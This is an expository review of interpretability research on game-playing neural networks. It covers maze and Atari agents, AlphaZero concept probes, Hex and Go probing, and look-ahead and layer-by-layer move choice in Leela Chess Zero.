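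Interventions on the network's activations give clearer evidence. Some channels in the fifth convolutional layer had strongly negative values at places the agent still had to visit. When the agent collected a key, the values around that key rose to near zero. The researchers put the agent in a cross-shaped maze with an object in each arm and set the activations to zero in three of the arms. The agent then went into the fourth arm every time, though the others were open. It avoided the same arms when the objects were rearranged, and zeroing 13 of the layer's 32 channels was enough to produce this effect. A map of places still to visit is conceptual because it depends on what the agent has to do there, so at least some judging in this network happens before the dense layers.

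The researchers could also redirect the agent with a cruder method, adding the same number to every activation in a layer. Normally the agent went for the blue key first in 93% of trials. With 4.8 added throughout the fifth convolutional layer, it went for the green key first in 94%. Offsets in the earlier convolutional layers also changed its choice. The gem was easiest to select from the first layer, where the best offset sent the agent to the gem in 50% of trials, compared with 3% in the fifth. These results don't establish that the network chooses its target throughout the convolutional layers, because a change in the first layer could simply distort what the agent sees, so that it picks a different target by mistaking one object for another.

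In the Heist agent's later convolutional layers, the same channels responded to all of its targets at different strengths, whereas the maze agent had separate channels for cheese. Sparse autoencoders trained on the fourth and fifth convolutional layers did not split the targets into separate features. These results come from one small network, mostly at a single point in its training, so we can't tell from them whether having several goals generally leads agents to share channels.

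### Atari networks

Much of the earlier research on agents that play from pixels used Atari games. The standard network for these games has only four hidden layers (the layers between input and output), three convolutional and one dense. Its input is the last four frames in greyscale, so it can detect motion. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future reward for taking each action, and the agent normally picks the action with the highest estimate.

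Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2018), in *An Atari Model Zoo for Analyzing, Visualizing, and Comparing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collected agents trained with seven different methods. The first layer contained edge detectors that were less crisp than those in image classifiers. Some channels in that layer responded to the edges of the screen, which may help the network locate objects, and others responded to blinking objects. In an agent that plays the submarine game Seaquest, the third convolutional layer contained a submarine detector. They found nothing comparable in agents produced by evolutionary methods, which test random changes to the weights instead of calculating which changes would help. Activity in those networks seemed more spread out. The arrangement of features therefore depends on how a network learns as well as on its layers.

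The last hidden layer, one step before the network chooses its action, contains sensory information as well as judgements. In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Ben Zrihem and Mannor (2016) recorded this layer's 512 activations in 120,000 game states and mapped the states so that those with similar activations were close together. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to destroy a wall of bricks, the states in which the agent was digging a tunnel through the bricks were in a different region from those that came after. The tunnel matters because it lets the ball bounce around above the bricks and score many points safely. Within each region, the ball's position, a plain sensory fact, separated the clusters, and in the digging phase so did its direction.

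In Seaquest, the same layer separated states by how much oxygen the submarine had left and whether it had picked up a diver. The agent was supposed to rescue divers, but it sometimes shot at them as though they were enemies. In one of these cases, a map of influential pixels showed that the network was responding to the diver. Such a map can't show whether the agent recognised the diver and misjudged what to do, or never learned to tell divers from enemies.

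### Atari layers and the human brain

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, compared each layer's activations with the raw pixels in DQNs that play Pong, the driving game Enduro and Space Invaders. For Pong, they also compared each layer with hand-labelled positions of the ball and paddles and the velocity of the ball. Each comparison is a correlation that, like the CKA comparisons of image networks, measures how closely two descriptions of the same game frames agree on which frames are similar.

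In Pong, the first layer had a correlation of 0.9 with the pixels. The hand-labelled facts, all of them sensory, had almost no correlation with the pixels (0.058), but reached 0.53 with the third layer and 0.55 with the fourth. The network seems to finish working out where things are only in the third layer, its last convolutional one, and this information still shapes the fourth, its last hidden layer. The output layer only computes weighted sums, so any more complicated judgement, such as whether the paddle can reach the ball in time, must happen by the fourth layer. With so few layers, the network has little room for a section that makes judgements without also handling basic facts about position.

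The other two games showed different patterns. In Space Invaders, the correlation with the pixels fell from 0.91 in the first layer to −0.16 in the last. In Enduro, all four layers were very similar to one another, so the interesting differences may be between channels within a layer.

A layer can rearrange information without losing it, so a falling correlation with the pixels doesn't show that the network discards irrelevant visual detail. Cross and colleagues tested directly for two irrelevant details: the weather and time of day in Enduro, which change the colours but not how one should drive, and the number of invaders left on the screen in Space Invaders. They measured how much information about these details each of the 64 channels in the third layer carried, and most carried some. One Enduro channel responded to cars and the sides of the road, while another responded to the score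 at the bottom of the screen, which has no bearing on how to drive. Because these measurements cover only the third layer, they don't show how quickly irrelevant detail fades with depth.

Cross and colleagues also scanned the brains of six people, who each played the three games for a total of four and a half hours. They used the network's activations to predict activity in different brain regions. Comparisons with image classifiers had sometimes shown a gradient, in which early layers match early visual areas and later layers match areas further along. Cross and colleagues found no clear gradient for Pong or Enduro and only a partial one for Space Invaders. Every region they examined, including the early visual areas, matched the third and fourth layers best.

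They explain this by noting that the early visual areas receive information already heavily processed by the eye and other structures, while the DQN needs its first two layers to get beyond raw pixels. They add that a deeper network might show a gradient. Brain regions did differ in which channels of the third layer they matched. Early visual areas tended to match channels that carried the irrelevant details, while parietal areas, which help link vision to movement, tended to match channels that ignored them. A division of labour across several brain regions thus appeared among the channels of a single layer in the network.

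The researchers also used the hidden layers to predict whether the human players would move left or right. The last two layers were the most useful for Enduro and Space Invaders, while the first two contributed more for Pong, the simplest of the three games. The depth at which information useful for acting appears may therefore depend on how complex the game is.

### Units with more than one job

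A layer could represent objects and judgements in separate units, or a single unit could respond to both. Neuroscientists call the second case mixed selectivity. Moneta, Grossman and Schuck (2024) argue in *Representational spaces in orbitofrontal and ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on the brain's frontal areas, that it is common in the late layers of reinforcement-learning networks. They cite, for example, an agent with memory whose units responded to combinations of the current context and the strength of a visual signal. In another agent, which had to find rewards in a spatial environment, only 10% to 50% of units were selective for value, though this count covers all four layers, not just the late ones.

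Later layers can still use two kinds of information separately when single units mix them. Suppose one unit's activation is the value plus the position of an object, and another's is the value minus the position. Adding the two activations cancels the position, and subtracting them cancels the value. The next layer can do either with a weighted sum, and so can a linear probe. A researcher who looks at one unit at a time would find value and position mixed in each.

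Moneta and colleagues think these late layers resemble the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area involved in valuing options, where neurons also respond to mixtures of value and context. They acknowledge that the evidence is inconclusive. Few studies have compared the two directly, and Cross and colleagues found no link between their Atari networks and activity in this area.

Choosing an action and estimating value can also share a network. In *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration*, Suhaimi, Lim and colleagues (2022) trained agents and mice to move an object into a reward zone. They compared 1,620 versions of the agent, some with one network for both policy and value and others with a separate network for each. Agents that performed well had many units that reflected the policy and many that reflected the value. In shared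 networks, a larger proportion of one kind tended to come with a smaller proportion of the other, but both kinds were most plentiful in deep, shared networks. In the mice, 74% of the neurons involved in the task responded to more than one aspect of it.

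## At what depth do game concepts appear in AlphaZero and similar networks?

Unlike an agent that plays from pixels, a chess network receives the location of every piece as input, so it has little sensory processing to do and almost all of its computation concerns what the position means. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) reports that many chess concepts take shape gradually over several layers, and that at least one becomes clearer all the way through the network. If networks needed depth mainly for sensing, these concepts should have been easy to read from the first few layers.

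### The AlphaZero network

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its network estimates a policy and a value for each position, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore continuations. Training moves the policy towards the moves the search favoured and the value towards the game's result. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search.

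The input consists of 119 channels of 8 by 8 squares. Twelve mark where the pieces stand in the current position, one for each type of piece on each side. The others give the seven previous positions and facts such as castling rights and whose turn it is. The torso has 20 residual blocks, each of which counts as a layer and produces 256 channels, or 16,384 activations.

If x stands for the activations of one layer, the next layer computes

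max(0, x + g(x)),

where g consists of two convolutions. Because of the residual connection, which adds x, a feature persists unless a later layer cancels or overwrites it.

### A probe for every layer

McGrath and colleagues probed for concepts with numerical values, written c below. For example, "has both bishops" has a value of 1 or 0. They took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and several kinds of pawn structure.

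The positions came from 100,000 human games. Most probes trained on 100,000 positions, though rarer yes-or-no concepts had as few as about 50,000, and the test set contained up to 30,000 others. For activations z, a probe predicts

p(z) = w · z + b,

or σ(w · z + b) for a yes-or-no concept, where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the weights w and the constant b to minimise

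(1/N) Σ (p(z_n) − c_n)² + λ (Σ |w_i| + |b|).

The first term is the average squared error over the N positions. The second penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe is sparse and uses only a small fraction of the 16,384 activations.

The score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − Σ (c_n − p(z_n))² / Σ (c_n − c̄)²,

where c̄ is the concept's average. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so guessing again gives 0.

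A probe can score high for reasons other than the network's computation, and McGrath and colleagues controlled for several of them. They trained probes on the raw input to measure how well a linear model could predict the concepts without the network. They trained probes on an untrained network to measure how much of the score came from spreading the input over more numbers. To check that a probe couldn't fit any target at all, they also trained probes to predict random numbers, and these scored zero at every layer. They then repeated the analysis on a second network trained from a different random start and got very similar curves.

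### How the concepts change with depth

The probes covered every layer at many points in training. Many concepts were barely readable in any layer until about 32,000 of the million training steps, and then quickly became more readable. In the trained network, the concepts followed several different patterns across the layers.

| Concept | How readable it is at different depths |
|---|---|
| Material of one side | easy to read everywhere, including the input |
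| Check; a possible capture of the opponent's queen | rises over the early layers |
| Stockfish's total score for the position | r² above 0.75 after 10 layers |
| Opponent's threat of mate in one | rises throughout the network |
| Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance | peak early, then fall |
| Own pawns on squares of the bishop's colour | hard to read everywhere |

A sparse probe can read a surprisingly large part of the total score halfway through the network, given that this score combines all of Stockfish's other concepts. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, the journal version of the study, describe a typical curve that rises quickly and levels off after about layer 10. They infer that the later layers either select the move or compute features outside the set of concepts they tested.

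If the later layers only select moves, the network has something like a boundary between judging positions and choosing moves. The later layers may instead continue to judge the position by computing unfamiliar features that the probes miss. The curve for mate threats keeps rising in these layers, which suggests that judging continues there, at least in part. Detecting a mate threat requires working out what the opponent could do next, so the network looks at least one move ahead even without the search. The list of concepts also came entirely from human players and programmers. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a follow-up, argues that studying the machine through human knowledge limits what researchers can find.

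A second method, which does not depend on a list of concepts, also shows conceptual processing starting early. McGrath and colleagues used non-negative matrix factorisation, as Hilton and colleagues had done for CoinRun, to find mixtures of channels that tend to be active together. One mixture in the first layer marked squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, but only up to three squares away, because longer moves take more layers to compute. Another, in layer 3, counted how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help the network work out exchanges. Both are conceptual by the test of imagining the same picture under different rules.

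The final layers also retain basic information about the pieces. One activation in the centre of the board responds to opposing central pawns in all 20 layers. The policy head needs information about where the pieces are to favour legal moves. Another activation responds to different features at different depths. In layer 1, it responds to an opposing bishop near the centre. Later it responds to an opposing pawn on the central square e4, and finally to a knight in position to attack that square.

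These descriptions are less secure than the probe results. The descriptions of the mixtures come from inspecting a sample of positions, and most mixtures in the later layers remain unexplained. The roles of single activations are inferred from their correlations with the pieces on the board over 1.4 million positions, but these correlations can also arise because certain pieces tend to appear together.

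### Why some concepts become harder to read

Stockfish's scores for threats, material and imbalance (a comparison of which types of pieces each side has) become less readable in later layers after they first appear, even though residual connections might be expected to preserve them. McGrath and colleagues suggest that later layers may use the information and then discard it, or may encode it in a form that a weighted sum can't extract.

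A made-up example shows how the second could happen. Suppose a late layer has one activation that is high when "the queen is under attack" and "this is an endgame" are both true or both false, and another that is high when the position is an endgame. Together they determine whether the queen is under attack, but no weighted sum of the two does.

On either explanation, McGrath and colleagues think these concepts are probably intermediate results that help later layers but do not feed directly into the policy or the value. In a separate experiment, they tried to predict the value from a weighted sum of six Stockfish concepts. Imbalance contributed almost nothing, which supports their view, but threats did contribute, so a concept can still be related to the value after it becomes harder to read.

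AlphaZero may also learn to evaluate positions differently from Stockfish. Stockfish's material score adjusts the piece count for the position, and its threat score depends on how serious its programmers considered each kind of threat. If AlphaZero's later layers weigh threats differently, a probe for Stockfish's threat score will do worse even though the layers represent the threats well. The material score became less readable from the later layers only after about 100,000 training steps, when the network already played well, which fits this explanation. The high accuracy of probes for specific threats, such as a possible queen capture, also fits, because whether such a threat exists doesn't depend on how it is weighed.

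### What a probe's score can show

A rising curve can't mean that the network is adding information about a concept. The raw board already contains all the information about any concept, and each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so no layer can add to that information.

McGrath and colleagues reply that their scores measure usable information instead. An encrypted photograph contains as much information as the original, but nobody can see what it shows. Similarly, a network may turn information that is hard to extract into a form that a weighted sum can extract. The depth at which a concept appears is therefore meaningful, but only relative to the kind of probe, since a more powerful probe might find the same concept several layers earlier.

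The sparsity penalty can also shift a curve. One concept, the difference in material between the two sides, counts a pawn as 1, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9. This difference is a weighted sum of the input, so an unrestricted linear probe could compute it exactly without the network. Yet the sparse probes predicted it poorly from the input and better from deeper layers. Their curve therefore shows where the network concentrates the count in a few activations rather than where the count first becomes available.

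In another example from McGrath and colleagues, a channel might mark the opponent's queen whenever it can be captured. A sparse probe could use fewer weights by checking only the squares where this happens most often, but it would then miss captures elsewhere. They accept this limitation to keep probes simple, and they suggest several more refined kinds of probe.

They also acknowledge that no r² threshold establishes that a concept is present. They recommend comparing scores across layers, since all the probes for a concept are trained the same way, and they regard sharp jumps as the best evidence. Comparing layers helps with concepts that are hard to predict in general, but it doesn't remove the problem with sparsity. If one layer stores a concept in ten activations and the next spreads it over a thousand, the score falls even though both layers contain it.

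A probe's r² can fall below 1 because the network represents something the concept leaves out. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the layer-10 probe for Stockfish's total score was most wrong. In all 12 extreme cases where the probe favoured White more than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can leave out such a capture because Stockfish's search plays exchanges out to the end. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to take the capture into account.

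Even an accurate probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept, and the network may not use what the probe detects. Testing the probe on new positions shows only that the correlation holds there too. The usual next step is to change the concept in the input and see how the output changes, but chess concepts are hard to change one at a time. For example, if a threatened queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem but may produce combinations of activations that never occur in play. McGrath and colleagues left such tests to others, and researchers have since run some on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source relative of AlphaZero.

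### Hex

In the board game Hex, two players take turns filling hexagonal cells, and each tries to build a chain between two opposite edges. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) probed an AlphaZero-style agent that plays on a 9 by 9 board. Its network has eight layers of 512 neurons and receives the board as a flat list. Every first-layer neuron can use information from every cell, so small receptive fields can't delay a concept the way they do in chess. But the design doesn't specify which cells are neighbours. The network learned this from play, and by late in training its first-layer weights almost exactly reproduced the layout of the board.

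Lovering and colleagues probed for nine patterns that Hex players learn. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces with two empty cells between them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other to connect the pieces. The researchers tested two versions of each pattern. In the short-term version, chains link the pattern to the player's edges, so using it wins the game. The long-term version has no such links and is useful only later.

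They generated 2,500 boards for each concept. To make boards without the pattern, they moved the pieces that formed it elsewhere. As a control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way. The rearranged boards held the same information but made no sense as Hex positions, so we could learn nothing about the network's grasp of the game from a probe that did equally well on them. The score, called selectivity, is accuracy on real boards minus accuracy on rearranged ones.

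Probes detected the long-term versions of concepts best in the middle layers and the short-term versions best in the final layers. Networks with two and four layers showed the same order. Lovering and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that short-term concepts may need more layers because they depend on the whole board, or may appear near the output because they bear directly on the next move.

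The design of the boards allows another interpretation. When chains already connect a pattern to both edges, the player who has the pattern is about to win, and moving its pieces breaks the connection. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting which player is winning, information the last layers have to supply to the value head anyway. The experiment may have found two different properties at two depths instead of one pattern whose representation moves between layers.

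Lovering and colleagues see a similar order in the chess results, where readability peaks in higher layers for check than for imbalance. They present this as an informal comparison. It is hard to rely on for concepts whose scores barely change after layer 10, because the highest-scoring layer may be barely better than its neighbours.

The Hex study also tested whether the agent could use the concepts, using specially built boards on which it would lose unless it completed the pattern correctly. By the end of training, it could use all seven patterns that help a player connect pieces. It was less reliable with the other two, which concern cells not worth filling, and still made pointless moves in about a quarter of the tests. The agent can therefore act on most of the concepts, but, as Lovering and colleagues note, the tests don't show that its moves depend on the activations that the probes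 read.

### Go

In the chess and Hex studies, a programmer had to define each concept. Many ideas in Go are too vague to define in code. In *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, Tomlin, He and Klein (2022) therefore used 458,182 comments that human reviewers had written about 9,524 games. They trained probes to predict which of 30 common Go terms the reviewer had mentioned for each position. They trained other probes to detect four patterns defined by rules, such as a wall (four adjacent stones of one colour in a row).

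The study probed the raw board and every layer of two networks. One network had learned to imitate moves from 228,000 games, and the other, ELF OpenGo, had learned by reinforcement learning, much as AlphaZero did. Each probe's score was the probability that it ranks a random position with the label above a random position without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

In both networks, the rule-based patterns were most readable in early layers and the commentators' terms in later ones. Scores for the patterns averaged 0.96 in the imitation network and 0.98 in ELF OpenGo, while scores for the terms averaged 0.68 and 0.70. The scores of individual words were closely correlated between the two networks (0.97). Since the networks differ in design as well as training, their agreement suggests that this order does not depend on reinforcement learning.

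Tomlin and colleagues conclude that the later layers encode abstractions like those in human commentary. The comments are noisy, though, because reviewers often discuss moves that nobody played and leave out things that both they and the player can see. "Up" scored only 0.56 and 0.58, presumably because it has many ordinary uses. The probes predicted Go terms significantly better than 60 control words, but one control word, "opponents", scored 0.85 and 0.89, higher than most of the Go terms.

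Predicting a word in a comment is also a different task from detecting a pattern defined by a rule. For example, the imitation network's input already sorts stones by how many empty points they have next to them, which nearly determines whether there is an atari, the threat to capture stones on the next move. Yet the best probe predicted the word "atari" with a score of only 0.69. To predict the word, a probe has to estimate whether a reviewer would consider the threat worth mentioning, which depends on the rest of the position. The late peak for such words may therefore reflect judgements of importance more than recognition of the patterns themselves.

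### Newer chess networks

Later studies have turned to transformers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) probed an 18-layer network with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. The network learned chess as a sequence-prediction problem, not by self-play. The probes looked for six strategic ideas, including control of the centre and knights on well-supported advanced squares. The best probes reached 80–85% accuracy in layers 2 and 5, but accuracy had typically fallen to 50–65% by layer 15.

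Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a shift from human concepts towards "alien" ones. But the fall could have the same causes as in AlphaZero: the later layers may have already used the concepts or stored them in a less accessible form. A small neural network used as a probe, which could in principle read some non-linear encodings, also became less accurate in late layers. But it was less accurate than the simpler probes from the start, so this is weak evidence that the information had gone. The network also takes a candidate move as input along with the position, and its later layers may mainly evaluate that move. The study sampled only layers 2, 5, 10 and 15, so it can't show exactly where the fall happens or rule out a peak between those layers.

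In the same study, probes trained on ordinary chess positions identified the well-placed knights with 83.6% accuracy, but with only 72.4% accuracy in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares. Lomasov and colleagues attribute the drop to memorised patterns in the network. But the concept may be confounded with its context, because a probe that had learned to recognise the typical surroundings of such knights, instead of their role, would produce a similar drop.

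Other recent work examines the moves a network makes instead of what a probe can read. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) measures how the moves favoured at each layer would change Stockfish's concepts. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) ablated parts of Maia-3, an eight-layer network that imitates human players. Maia-3 takes the skill rating of the player to imitate as an input, so the same weights can produce weak or strong play.

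Litman removed each attention head in turn and measured how much the score of a given move changed. If m_l is the total size of these changes for the heads in layer l, the average depth of the computation behind the move is

Σ l · m_l / Σ m_l.

For knight forks that attack the king and queen together, this average moved 0.88 layers deeper as the rating rose from 700 to 2500. For forks by pawns, bishops and rooks, it moved 0.52 to 0.55 layers deeper. The average depth for blunders also increased, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though blunders became less likely at higher ratings, so greater confidence in good moves can't explain the shift. Litman found that deeper heads became more important while one shallow head contributed about the same at every rating. The measure covers only attention heads, which make up part of each layer, but it suggests that the depth of a computation can depend on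 the input within a single trained network.

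## How does a chess network's choice of move form across its layers?

McGrath and colleagues could not tell whether AlphaZero's later layers only select a move or also continue to evaluate the position. Researchers have since studied Leela Chess Zero, AlphaZero's open-source relative, and found that its choice of a move develops in overlapping phases. The first layers already rank some moves above others. The middle layers contain information about future moves, and the last layer can still change the choice, apparently to a safer move.

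### Leela's network

Like AlphaZero, Leela combines its network with search, but these studies are mainly about the network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined a version with 15 layers and roughly 100 million weights. It learned from games that earlier versions had played against themselves using search, and its policy head learned to predict how often the search would visit each move.

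The network is a transformer. Transformer language models keep a list of activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Leela's tokens are the 64 squares of the board, each with a list of 768 activations. Each layer updates these lists in two steps. First, 24 attention heads move information between squares. Each head computes a 64-by-64 table that sets how much each square receives from every other. Then a feed-forward step processes each square separately.

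The policy head scores a move using only the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands, called the target square. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that earlier layers would also store information about a move on those two squares.

Leela's input includes the pieces and, for each square, the squares that some type of piece could reach from it in one move. Leela is therefore given much of its board's layout, which the Hex network had to learn from play. Researchers number Leela's layers from 0 to 14, so layer 10 is the eleventh.

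### Patching one square at a time

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White's only winning move puts a knight on g6. Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the rook's move is the third. A network that looks ahead should need information about h4 to choose the knight move, even though the knight never goes there.

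Activation patching can test this. The researchers run the network on the puzzle and record the log odds of the winning move, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is its probability. They then change the position slightly, for example by removing a piece, and save the resulting activations. Next, they run the original puzzle again, but replace one square's 768 activations in one layer with the saved ones and let the rest of the network continue. If the log odds fall sharply, the output depended on information held at that square in that layer. Covering every square in every layer takes 960 runs per puzzle.

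To separate look-ahead from simpler rules of thumb, Jenner and colleagues generated many small random changes and kept those that strongly affected Leela's output but hardly affected a smaller, weaker Leela network. Similarly, they started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess and discarded any that the weaker network could solve or that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500.

The squares where patching had the largest effect changed with depth. In the early layers, it was the square that the researchers had altered, as expected, because nothing else differs in the input. In the middle layers, the target square of the third move became important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Excluding the altered square and the target squares of the first and third moves, patching the most influential square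 in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average. After layer 12, patching the target square of the first move had the largest effect.

The opponent's reply had no comparable effect. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that suppressing it doesn't make the first move worse.

### From the third move back to the first

Information about the third move can influence the first move only if it gets from one target square to the other. Jenner and colleagues found one route by patching attention heads one at a time. L12H12, a head in layer 12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of the 4,096 entries in its attention table was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first's.

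Setting this entry to zero lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 turns a probability of 50% into 18%. Setting the other 4,095 entries to zero together had much less effect. L12H12 therefore helps explain why the important square changes around layer 12. But zeroing the one entry had a smaller effect in most puzzles, so there must be other routes.

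Jenner and colleagues also found heads whose tables resemble the moves of a particular piece. Of the network's 360 heads, they counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To test whether these heads help work out the consequences of a future move, they used puzzles that continue beyond the third move. If a rook made the third move, they stopped the rook heads from carrying information from the rook's target square to any square except the one the rook came from. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or choosing a random square, had little effect.

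Working out where a piece can move is about the most basic task in chess, but the piece heads that do it are spread fairly evenly across all 15 layers of this network.

Patching shows that a square's activations matter, but not what they represent. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to name the third move's target square. It gives each square y the score

(U h_y) · (V h_t),

where h_y is the square's list of activations, h_t is the list for the first move's target square, and U and V are matrices that the probe learns. A head compares squares in the same way. The probe named the right square in 92% of puzzles after layer 12, where it did best, compared with 15% for a network with random weights. Its accuracy mostly rose through the layers before that, so the third move doesn't suddenly become readable at one depth.

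The score is high partly because Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that Leela had solved and that each had a single best line. They don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and they don't have a precise account of how it looks ahead.

### Other puzzles and longer lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that these mechanisms depend heavily on the type of puzzle. The study sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. In the example above, the first two moves land on g6 and the third lands elsewhere. Head L12H12 mattered most in puzzles with this pattern. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect.

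L12H12 therefore stood out in the earlier results partly because of the dataset. The first two moves share a target square in 83% of the puzzles that Jenner and colleagues kept, compared with 47% before filtering, because hard puzzles often begin with a sacrifice. L12H12 also played a larger part in lines that ended in checkmate, while another head in the same layer, L12H17, was more active in longer lines that did not.

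Cruz also tested whether the network looks further ahead. Patching the target square of the fifth move affected the output in most types of puzzle, and probes found a little information about the seventh move. L12H12 appeared to carry information back from these later moves too, as long as the squares formed a suitable pattern. Cruz takes this as a sign that the network has learned a general mechanism not tied to a particular number of moves ahead.

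In another experiment, Cruz used 609 positions with two good first moves, each with a probability of about 50%. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other. The network therefore seems to evaluate more than one line at a time, which Jenner and colleagues had not tested. Cruz can't tell whether any of this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Either way, information about future moves affects the choice, mainly in the middle and later layers.

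### Adapting the logit lens

Patching shows where useful information is, and the logit lens shows which move the network would choose at each depth. Haoxing Du applied the lens to the Go network Leela Zero, but only to measure how far each layer's policy was from the final one. Researchers at the German institute Fraunhofer HHI later adapted the lens to Leela's chess network in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*.

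They had to adapt it because of the way Leela rescales its activations. If h is the list of activations for one square, a layer computes

h′ = N(a·h + attention),
h″ = N(a·h′ + feed-forward),

where a is a constant of about 2.34. The function N subtracts the average of the list, divides by its standard deviation and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. In most newer transformers, the residual path is a plain running sum that such rescaling leaves alone, so one can take the sum at any layer, rescale it once and pass it to the output head. Leela rescales the path itself twice in every layer. Activations taken from layer 5 would reach the policy head without the 18 rescalings that normally follow.

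The researchers solve this by running the later layers with their contributions removed. To read layer 5, they set the attention and feed-forward terms in layers 6 to 14 to zero and remove the constants those layers would normally add, but keep every N. The policy head then reads all 64 squares as usual. This requires no training. Some versions of the lens learn to imitate the network's final output, so they would tend to hide any differences from it.

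### Playing strength by layer

The researchers entered the policy from each depth in a tournament, along with the full network. Each pair of players played 200 openings twice, swapping colours, and each player always chose its most probable move. The results are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 91%.

| Policy read after | Elo rating | Average gain per layer since the row above |
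|---|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 | |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 258 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 77 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 18 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 35 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 239 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 314 |
| Layer 14 (full network) | 2268 | 598 |

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* divides this progress into three phases: rapid gains up to layer 5, a plateau up to about layer 10, and a steep rise from about layer 11, with the largest gains beginning at layer 12. The same pattern appeared when the policies picked moves at random according to their probabilities, and when they played other programs on Lichess. The solve rate on puzzles also rose steeply in the last phase, especially on difficult ones, where it improved up to 24.8 times as fast as in the middle phase.

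Even the early policies can play complete games, but the tournament had no player that chose legal moves at random, so it is hard to know how much skill a rating of 351 or 609 represents. The ratings then rise with every layer, which is more informative.

### Reordering the moves

A network could improve with depth simply by becoming surer of its early preferences. To check this, the researchers measured the entropy of each policy,

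H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is high when the probability is spread over many moves and low when it is concentrated in a few. They also compared the order in which each layer and the full network rank the moves, using Kendall's τ. This is the share of pairs of moves that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders.

Suppose one layer gives four moves probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. If a later layer changes these to 85%, 10%, 4% and 1%, the network has become more certain but ranks the moves in the same order, so the entropy falls from 1.85 to 0.78 and τ is 1. If the later layer instead gives the four moves 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the network is no more certain than before but ranks them in reverse order, so the entropy is still 1.85 and τ is −1.

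Leela behaves more like the second case. In 10,000 positions from computer games, the median entropy changed little with depth, while τ was negative in the early layers and stayed low until about layer 12, where it rose sharply. Counting only moves that had been among the top five in some layer gave nearly the same results, so the reordering isn't just noise among very weak moves. These are typical values, but in some positions the network settled on its final choice very early.

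One puzzle shows how much the ranking of moves can change across layers. Black wins by sacrificing a knight on g3 and, after a pawn captures it, checkmating with a rook on h6. The lens favours queen moves before layer 0 and captures from layer 0 to layer 5. The knight sacrifice leads in layers 6 to 8, but a check that loses the queen overtakes it in layers 9 and 10. In layer 12, the lens gives the rook's move to h6 a probability of 52%. The sacrifice leads again after layer 13, with 49%, and the full network gives it 88%.

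### Forgotten puzzles

Sometimes an intermediate layer finds the solution to a puzzle, but the full network plays a different move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* calls these forgotten puzzles. The full network solved 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and the published figures imply that roughly 450 of the others were forgotten. Forgotten puzzles also occurred in four other Leela networks.

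The researchers collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles that were hard enough to require look-ahead. They kept only those in which the full network finds the remaining moves once given the first. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles. The winning first move is usually a check or a capture, but in 68.3% of cases the network replaced it with a quiet move.

In the following forgotten puzzle, Black can checkmate in two moves, starting with a queen capture on f1. The table shows the probabilities of four queen moves as percentages.

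| Policy read after | Takes on f1 (wins) | Takes on h2 | To d7 | To c8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Layer 0 | 45.7 | 23.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 5 | 66.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer 11 | 60.3 | 23.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Layer 12 | 88.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Layer 13 | 30.6 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 2.4 |
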